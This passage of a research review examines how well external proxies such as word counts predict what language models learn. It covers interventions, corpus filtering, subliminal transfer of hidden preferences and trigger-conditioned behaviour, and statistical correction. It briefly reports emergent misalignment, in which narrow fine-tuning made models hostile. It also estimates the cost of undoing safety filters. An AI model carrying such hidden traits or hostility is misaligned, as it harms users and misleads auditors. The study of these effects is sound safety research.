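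They also tested this in practice with the task about Mary and John. A flexible search reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the search itself had in effect learned to solve it.

One reply is that a true description of a mechanism should work on new cases. IIA was low in tests on names absent from the search's training data. Another reply is to restrict the search to linear directions. As a 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the IIA of this restricted search followed the model's accuracy much more closely. The restriction might miss information in a nonlinear form, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known pretrained large language model with a causal variable encoded that way.

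Later work from the same group found that this limit is not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a search only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS to test a deliberately false hypothesis on Pythia-1B, that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping activations from "the woman" into a sentence about "the man" made plural verbs more likely, even though the model follows no such rule. The search had combined a direction that distinguishes gender with an unrelated one that controls the verb.

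A more plausible hypothesis can fail in the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team found activations that seemed to record whether an addition carries a one, as in 27 + 64. Swapping them changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing them lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on them. The team acknowledges that backup components could partly explain why the drop was so small.

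The team also proved a version of its result for ordinary DAS, under stricter assumptions, so this objection may also apply to the direction for verb tense in OLMo 2. The random direction and the untrained network are useful controls against a poor baseline or an overly flexible search. They would not expose a false connection between two real directions, because such a connection requires a trained network and a carefully chosen direction.

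Researchers could test this result further by running the same search for a rule the model has no reason to follow, such as that the year determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. If that search succeeded about as well, the result for tense would lose much of its value. They could also remove the tense direction and check whether the model still chose the right verbs. The Stanford team's ablations switched off whole attention and MLP outputs, so they are evidence that the year's tokens matter but do not isolate the tense direction.

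## Changing the training text: whether corpus content governs what is learned

Interventions on activations can show what a trained model relies on. To test directly whether the training text changes what a model learns, researchers alter the text, train again and compare the two models. If nothing else changes, any difference between them comes from the text or from random variation between training runs.

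Few researchers can afford to train a large model from scratch on altered text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text rather than text about weapons because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Many other teams fine-tune a finished model on text they have written. This costs far less, but a finished model can attach new facts to its existing representations of countries, animals and colours, so it may learn differently from a model trained from scratch.

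### The same facts with and without co-occurrence

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented countries with capital cities and gave each capital a famous animal, so no model could have seen these facts before. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

The team wrote the facts in two ways. The "Narrative" text states each fact directly, in ten different wordings, while the "Referencing" text only implies it. A "Referencing" passage might give a colour to each of three cities, with green for Copperton, and then add that the capital of Andoria is green. Andoria appears equally often with all three cities, so a reader has to match the colours to find the capital.

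These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B after fine-tuning on one text or the other:

| Type of question | Example | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with a list of animals | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
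| Two-step | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The larger version, with 70 billion parameters, did no better on two-step questions after training on the Narrative text (35.0%).

A further test used negation. The team compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not":

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "is") / P(Copperton | "is not")

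A model that knows the fact should have a ratio well above 1. After training on the Narrative text, the models had a ratio close to 1, although they strongly preferred the right city to other cities. They had apparently learned that the two names go together, which is roughly what a co-occurrence count measures, but not how the names are related.

An evaluator who counted names in the two texts would have expected the Narrative model to know the facts better. The count is good enough for simple questions, which both models answered perfectly, but the other model did better on every question that required using the fact.

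Zhang and colleagues reset the fine-tuned layers to their original values, starting from one end of the network, to find where each kind of learning was stored. After training on the Narrative text, answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, whereas after training on the Referencing text they depended on the lowest third. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third in both cases. The team then trained a model on the Narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers and trained it again, which raised accuracy on two-step questions from 38.8% to 51.2%.

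However, the locations aren't fixed. When the team trained only the lowest layers, two-step accuracy stayed at about 40%, probably because the model learned the co-occurrences in those layers instead.

The texts also differ in more than co-occurrence. Each Referencing passage is a small two-step puzzle, so some of the improvement may come from practice at connecting statements. The advantage was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where accuracy on multi-step questions was 27.4% before fine-tuning, 61.3% after fine-tuning on plain statements, and 74.6% after fine-tuning on Referencing text. Pretraining may also work differently, since a large corpus usually states a common fact in far more than ten ways.

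### Removing a subject from the corpus

Developers who filter pretraining text for safety use a subject's absence from the corpus as a proxy for the model not knowing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology related to biological threats.

To build the filter, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. In one version, a small classifier then screened the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

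The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but relatively harmless knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gave the correct one 46% of the time, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models performed at about chance level on that version, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

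The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps had undone earlier safeguards, including post-training unlearning. The absence of this kind of knowledge from the corpus was therefore a fairly good sign that the model lacked it.

The content of the training text was a poor guide to what the model could do with help. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, so a model connected to a search engine could make up for much of what it had not learned. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents with deliberately false information about the subject, which often raised their scores. The team suspects that text resembling real biology helped the models guess, even though its facts were wrong.

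Filtering also seems to work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. Models trained on text without toxic content can still produce toxic text, and in some tests they were easier to manipulate than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

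A filter can also miss information in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford mention GPT-2, whose English training documents contained occasional French sentences. The model picked up some basic French from them, although a filter that judged whole documents would have classed these as English. They therefore compared removing whole medical documents with removing individual medical tokens, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

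slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, object that even careful filters "remain a proxy for what knowledge the final model will ultimately acquire". Their alternative is to use some of the removed documents, once every 50 training steps, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match a model trained on unfiltered text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The filtering-only model and the *DETER* model learned to predict the same text, so examining that text could not have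 revealed the difference in how easily they would relearn medicine.

The figure of 0.10 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, and a model can get better at this partly by learning how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues asked a larger model factual questions.

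Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that removing all viral proteins from the training data hurt predictions much more for some viral families than for others. They measured how well the models' predictions about mutations matched laboratory results. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the correlation fell by 0.34 for the family that includes HIV but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza, though each figure rests on fewer than ten experiments. In a related test, filtering hurt predictions most for the families that the unfiltered model had predicted best, so removing data on a family may change little if the model would have learned little from it anyway.

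Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of compute. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining it to be the harder part, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* and argue that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

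### Facts that no document states

A filter removes statements of a fact, but a model may be able to infer it from the remaining text. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and "City 50337", which stood for Paris.

A single distance puts the unknown city on a circle around the known one. A distance from a second known city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a distance from a third usually settles which is right. Each training document gave at most one distance, with some random error. The text also included no known city within 2,000 kilometres of City 50337, so it never mentioned City 50337 together with Paris.

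After fine-tuning, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, along with its country and what people ate there, without any of the distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. A co-occurrence count for "City 50337" and "Paris" would have been zero.

In the same study, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write down its definition. The models were unreliable at these inferences and could not define some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so newer models are probably better still.

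*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a related ability of models to use facts from earlier training text to explain examples they see later. It offers this ability as an explanation for an earlier finding that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable than from unreliable ones. If so, two documents with identical word counts can have different effects because of what the rest of the corpus implies about their sources.

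The near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* show that models do not always reconstruct what a filter removes. In the city experiment, about 5,000 training examples pointed to each hidden place, whereas a corpus may contain much less indirect evidence about a laboratory technique. As with the sentences that paired two months, the effect of a deletion depends on how much indirect evidence remains, which a search for the fact itself cannot measure.

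### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which a model picked up a preference from training text that seemed to contain no evidence of it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before the fine-tuning. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning. It did not occur when the teacher and student came from different original models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

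Every external proxy fails here. The word "owl" never appears in the student's training data, so its count is zero and it is absent from any co-occurrence graph. No ontology connects owls to particular three-digit numbers either.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explained the effect through the models' activations. They averaged the difference between the teacher's activations with the animal prompt and with a neutral one, giving a vector v. Adding v to the original model's activations largely reproduced the preference. Fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's activations in almost the same direction, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the new behaviour. This also explains why the teacher and student need a common origin, since another model may represent owls with a different direction.

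A measurement of the model's internals could also predict which training sets would have an effect, although all of them looked like lists of numbers. Across 16 animals, the more effectively adding the direction v changed the original model's stated preference, the more strongly the preference passed to a student, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding v had no effect, and the students didn't acquire the preference.

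Other researchers questioned how robust the effect is. Most experiments with open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

B has r columns and A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank r = 8 adjusts 64,000.

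*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, and in 12.9% when tested with an empty one. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

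Using the same prompt for training and testing was not always enough. At rank 32, the figure was 16.0% with an empty prompt in both stages, but 95.7% with a prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. An auditor who tested a student with only one prompt could easily have missed the preference. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) contradict part of that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they chose a suitable learning rate for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named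 cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly with 500,000 different sequences, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues reported each setup at the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer, so their figures show what is possible rather than what a typical developer should expect. Still, the same 25,800 sequences had almost no effect under one training method and a very large one under another, so inspecting the sequences alone could not have predicted both results.

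"Preference" may also be too strong a word. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, about as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and much more often than the original model (8%). Here the students had mainly acquired the topic. But students named crimson as a favourite colour in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and only 3% when the teacher hated it. Amjith and colleagues also found that training on numbers moved the students' representations of unrelated pictures towards those of pictures of the teacher's topic, whatever the teacher's attitude to it.

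*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that skills can spread as well as animal preferences. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then collected its answers to unrelated instructions and removed any that mentioned letters or spelling. Students trained on the remaining answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% in the best setup and to 44.1% in the basic one. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

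In another test, the teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts, and to none with men's names. For a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, students learned almost nothing from the teacher's text except the format of the answers. They made progress only when they were also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible. They did not systematically study when it happens.

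Developers who train on text from other models cannot depend on influence estimates to find and remove the examples that cause subliminal learning, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). In some of its tests, training on the tokens with the lowest estimated influence produced as much subliminal learning as training on a random selection.

### Narrow text with broad effects

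Training text can change a model far beyond the text's own subject, as when the bad career advice caused emergent misalignment in OLMo 3. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists other examples, including insecure computer code and risky financial advice. The change need not be harmful. After fine-tuning on bird names from the 19th century, a model acted as if it were living in that century, even on other subjects.

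A taxonomy of harms would place insecure code under cybersecurity. An evaluator who relied on it would test a model fine-tuned on insecure code for more insecure code, but the taxonomy would give them no reason to check whether the model had also become hostile in ordinary conversation. Some models can describe how fine-tuning changed them. After one model was fine-tuned on insecure code, its output described its code as insecure, although the training examples contained no such description.

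How far the behaviour spreads also depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Anna Soligo and others in which penalising departures from the original model kept the misalignment within its narrow subject. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments on subliminal learning, similar penalties made the hidden preference stronger. A method that limits the effects of one kind of training text therefore may not limit those of another.

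## How to validate a proxy before relying on it

A proxy that works for one model may fail for another model, subject or training method. An evaluator therefore needs to test it on the case at hand before a safety conclusion depends on it. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. State which of the four claims (output, encoding, use or change) the conclusion needs.
2. Fix the pass mark before seeing any results.
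3. Draw a random sample of cases, and add rare and high-stakes ones.
4. Run the test that matches the claim, with controls.
5. Count the errors in each direction.
6. Repeat the test after post-training and for each new version of the model.

### The claim and the pass mark

In psychology, construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers want to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as often happens with terms such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

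Evaluators who use proxies can also make claims that are too vague to test, such as "The model associates this disease with this group." A testable claim about what the model uses would be that suppressing the direction for the group changes the recommended treatment more often than suppressing a random direction does.

Evaluators need to set the pass mark before they see the results, because a small change in the standard can reverse the conclusion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the quality of 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. One property was situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge about itself. Based on the evidence, the paper judged this property "weakly implausible" overall in the models tested, which dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Stricter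 scoring of the same studies changed the judgement to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

A sensible pass mark depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If a developer uses a co-occurrence graph to filter hazardous text, a missed link may leave dangerous knowledge in the corpus, while a false flag only removes some useful documents. The developer might therefore accept 40% false flags but require good evidence that the graph misses fewer than 10% of the real links.

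### The sample

Suppose an evaluator has a graph that flags 30% of 10,000 concept pairs as linked, and wants to know how many of these pairs the model itself links. The evaluator can test this directly by intervening on the model's activations, but has time for only 200 interventions.

Testing only familiar pairs, for which prompts are easy to write, would make the graph look more accurate than it is, because word counts probably work best for those pairs. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from their questions doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for any of their questions.

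A random sample may contain hardly any of the cases that matter most. If 50 of the 10,000 pairs connect a chemical with a weapon, a random sample of 200 will include one of them on average, and 36% of such samples will include none. The evaluator should therefore also test all 50 and report those results separately.

Adding the weapons pairs to the random sample without weighting would distort the overall rate. Suppose the model links 44 of the 200 random pairs and 20 of the 50 weapons pairs. Combining the two groups gives 64 out of 250, or 25.6%. Weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 pairs gives 22.1%.

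### Errors in each direction

The tests need the controls that earlier experiments showed to be necessary, such as selectivity for probes and random directions for interventions. It also helps if the person running the interventions doesn't know which pairs the graph flagged, because knowing could lead them to search harder for links in those pairs.

Here are invented results for two different graphs, each tested on 200 random pairs:

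| | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged by the graph | 60 | 60 |
| Links found by intervention | 44 | 44 |
| False flags | 18 | 38 |
| Missed links | 2 | 22 |
| Share of flags that are false | 30% | 63% |
| Share of links missed | 5% | 50% |

Graph B misses half of the links, but an evaluator who compared only the totals would think the two graphs equally good, because both overestimate the share of linked pairs by 8 percentage points. A graph with 30 false flags and 30 misses would give exactly the right total.

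Graph A missed two of 44 real links, which looks good enough for the filter, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to about 15%, so the evaluator could not yet conclude that the rate is below 10%. Even with no misses, the evaluator would need at least 29 real links to conclude that, which means checking about 130 random pairs. Few evaluators report this kind of uncertainty. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

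False flags are a particular problem when the thing being measured is rare. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark for power-seeking, a language model judge flagged 51 runs across 2,800 tasks. If such a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, about 28 of the 51 flags would be false. The researchers had two people review a sample of the runs and used their verdicts to correct the estimate.

### Correcting many scores with a few measurements

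A biased proxy can still be useful when the evaluator wants an average over many cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines many easily obtained predictions with a small number of direct measurements. In one example, estimating the share of galaxies that are spiral, a classifier labels more than a million images and people label a small random sample. The sample shows how far off the classifier's average is.

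Let f be the proxy's score for a pair (1 if it flags a link and 0 if not) and Y the result of the intervention. The evaluator has only f for N pairs, and both f and Y for another n pairs. The estimate is

estimate = mean of f over the N pairs − mean of (f − Y) over the n pairs

The subtracted term is the proxy's average error, which the paper calls the rectifier. The estimate is unbiased however poor the proxy is. Its variance is

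variance = Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N

and the standard error is the square root of this. For Graph A, with N = 10,000 and n = 200:

average error = (18 − 2) / 200 = 0.08

estimate = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22

Var(f − Y) = 20/200 − 0.08² = 0.0936

variance = 0.0936/200 + (0.30 × 0.70)/10,000 = 0.000489

The standard error is 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Without the graph, the evaluator would estimate the share from the 200 interventions alone. That also gives 22%, but the variance is (0.22 × 0.78)/200 = 0.000858 and the standard error is 2.9 points. Graph A therefore makes the estimate more precise.

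Graph B also gives an estimate of 22%, because its average error is the same, (38 − 22)/200 = 0.08. But Var(f − Y) is 60/200 − 0.08² = 0.2936, which raises the standard error to 3.9 points, so the evaluator would have gotten a more precise estimate without the graph.

The reason is that

Var(f − Y) = Var(f) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(f, Y)

so the proxy adds more noise than it removes unless its covariance with the direct results is more than about half of its own variance. Graph A's covariance is 69% of its variance, and Graph B's is 21%.

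Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce this problem by giving the proxy a weight λ:

estimate = mean of Y + λ × (mean of f over the N pairs − mean of f over the n pairs)

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

The formula leaves out the proxy when λ is 0 and is the same as the original method when λ is 1. Interventions alone give a standard error of 2.93 points. Adding Graph A with a weight of 0.67 lowers it to 1.9 points, and adding Graph B with a weight of 0.21 lowers it slightly, to 2.85. Graph A therefore reduces the standard error as much as about 260 extra interventions would, and Graph B as much as about 11. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares automatic metrics in a similar way, and evaluators could use the same approach to choose between proxies.

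These figures treat the best weight as known, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few direct results. *PPI++* promises intervals that always improve on direct measurements alone, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is true only with enough of them. For data that follow a bell curve, the weighted method helps only if the correlation between proxy and direct result is greater than

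1 / √(n − 2)

With 200 interventions the threshold is 0.07, and both graphs' correlations (0.76 and 0.23) are well above it. With 20 interventions the threshold is 0.24, so using Graph B would make the estimate slightly worse. The formula is only a rough guide here because a link is a yes-or-no result. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same cases to set the weight and make the estimate tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. They recommend splitting the sample in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two estimates.

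The method also requires that the directly tested pairs be a random sample of the pairs the evaluator cares about, and that nobody has used their results to adjust the proxy. If the developer of Graph A chose its threshold for a link by looking at these 200 pairs, the errors in the table would be too low.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which correcting a proxy changes the conclusion. A student uses a language model as a judge to test whether a plain-writing feature improves an app's feedback. The judge prefers long answers and the feature makes answers shorter, so the judge's scores show no measurable effect. Correcting the scores with a random sample of human ratings shows that the feature helps.

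The correction improves the average but not the individual scores. An auditor could use it to estimate how many diseases a model links to an ethnic group, but would still need to test any particular disease directly. The correction also depends on the quality of the direct tests. If backup components hide some links from the interventions, the corrected estimate for all 10,000 pairs will be too low.

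### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A claim about the effect of changing a model needs more validation than a claim about the model as it is, because a proxy that matches the model today may not predict what a change will do. Medicine has the best-developed theory of this problem. Clinical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, instead of the outcome that matters to patients, such as death from heart disease. The surrogate corresponds to the proxy, the treatment to editing or retraining, and the patient's outcome to the model property that the evaluator cares about.

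In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out the conditions that follow. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, a simplified version is:

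- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome.
- P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Any effect of the treatment on the surrogate also changes the average outcome.

The condition that the treatment adds nothing is very hard to establish, because a small trial can easily miss a remaining effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

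The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the conditions matter. Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing them would prevent sudden death. The trial compared three drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because too many patients taking them had died. These drugs improved the surrogate, extra heartbeats, but patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

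*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) calls this the surrogate paradox. The paradox cannot happen if better surrogate values go with better outcomes, the treatment improves the surrogate, and the treatment does no harm among patients with the same surrogate value. The heart drugs probably did harm that the number of extra heartbeats didn't reflect.

A count of correct statements in a corpus can be similarly misleading, because the deliberately false biology documents in *Deep Ignorance* often raised the models' scores.

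Because Prentice's conditions are so hard to verify, agencies that decide which treatments to fund now use a more practical scale. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, describe three levels of evidence, each of which has an equivalent for proxies:

| Evidence | In medicine | For a proxy |
|---|---|---|
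| Plausibility | The surrogate is part of the disease process | A theory connects word statistics to representations |
| Association | Patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes | Facts with higher counts get more accurate answers |
| Effect of changes | Across trials, larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome | Across retraining runs, larger changes in the counts go with larger changes in the model |

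Most of the evidence for external proxies concerns plausibility or association, not whether a change in the proxy predicts a change in what it stands for. A developer could test this by removing twenty different sets of passages from a corpus, training a small model on each version, and checking whether the size of the drop in co-occurrence predicts the size of the drop in ability. In medicine, such evidence can be strong. Across 66 trials of treatments for kidney disease, the effect on the rate at which kidney function declined explained 97% of the variation in the effect on serious outcomes such as kidney failure. Under the standards of Germany's assessment agency and European guidance, a correlation of at least 0.85 between the two effects is high, though Taylor and colleagues note that no minimum has been agreed internationally.

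In practice, validation is often weaker. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, a review of cancer treatment appraisals in the UK, found 37 surrogates, of which 11 had support from randomised trials and 7 had no supporting evidence. In AI, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the trial-level approach to tests that developers run before release.

### Where the comparison breaks down

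Evaluators can't observe a model's mechanisms as clearly as doctors can count deaths. An intervention can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so the "true outcome" used to check the proxy may itself be wrong.

Models are easier to study than patients in another respect. As Weir and Taylor explain, each patient in a trial has two possible outcomes, one with each treatment, but researchers can observe only one. With a model, they can run the same prompt with and without an intervention and observe both outcomes. Retraining gives a less clean comparison because two training runs can differ by chance, and few teams could afford close to 66 runs.

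The most important difference is that a medical surrogate is measured in the patient after treatment, whereas an external proxy may not respond to the treatment at all. Fine-tuning a model doesn't change WordNet or the counts from its pretraining corpus. For example, the year OLMo 2 stated changed with the fine-tuning data, which counts of the pretraining text could not have predicted. The test therefore needs repeating after post-training, with counts that include the new text where possible.

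A proxy validated for one type of change may not be valid for another. Taylor and colleagues point out that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for deaths from heart disease for statins, but seems less predictive for fibrates, another type of cholesterol drug. Similarly, a count that predicts the effect of filtering a corpus may not predict the effect of unlearning.

Negative results can also be overgeneralized. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the warning from the heart trial to patients with quite different heart conditions. An evaluator who finds that a proxy fails for occupations shouldn't assume that it also fails for capitals.

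For a new version of a model, the evaluator can retest some of the old pairs to see what has changed, and add new random ones in case the developer has trained on the old set.

### Models with closed weights

Outsiders can test output claims on a closed model by prompting it. They can also test some change claims if the developer sells access to fine-tuning. Testing encoding and use claims requires access to the activations, so outsiders can do this only on open models and then argue that the closed model is similar.

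*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the effects of training data on small models often predicted the effects on large ones, even for two tasks on which the small models' accuracy was no better than random guessing. This is useful to a developer who wants to test a data filter on a small model before training a large one, but less useful to an outsider, who can't train a small model on a secret corpus.

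The evidence is more mixed for representations. Pierucci and colleagues discuss a study by Gröger, Wen and Brbić that tested whether capable models converge on the same representation of the world. After correcting for model size, Gröger and colleagues found much weaker evidence of overall similarity than earlier work had, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models. A finding that two diseases are neighbours in several open models is therefore more likely to apply to a closed model than a finding about the overall arrangement of diseases, though neither would show that the closed model uses the information.

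Claims about what information a model uses transfer least reliably between models. Even two models from the Qwen family differed widely in how often their implied year followed the date in the system prompt. The test may also work differently in another type of network. Barez and colleagues explain that many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer sends an input to a few of its many subnetworks. Patching the activations in one layer can change which subnetworks later layers select, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in the output.

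Barez and colleagues also warn that failing to find a deception mechanism in a simplified copy of a model does not show that the original has none. This applies even more to a separate open model, which developers never trained to copy the closed one.

An evaluator can estimate how risky it is to apply the proxy to a closed model by testing it on open models from several developers and checking how well the results for all but one predict the result for the remaining one. If a graph misses 5%, 6%, 8% and 40% of the links in four models, the average of about 15% is not close to any of the four results. The evaluator should report the whole range and assume that the proxy could do as badly on the closed model as it did on the worst open one, or worse.

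Even direct access to the model would not settle whether test results apply to real use, which Uuk and colleagues call external validity. None of the 19 studies they assessed scored highly on it. They add that researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity responsibly when testing for the most dangerous abilities. Proxies have the same limitation when researchers validate them on a harmless subject, such as medicine, and then apply them to weapons.

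Developers of closed models could resolve much of the uncertainty about claims of what a model encodes and uses without releasing the weights. An outside evaluator could choose 200 pairs and set the pass mark, and the developer could run the interventions and publish the numbers of false flags and misses.
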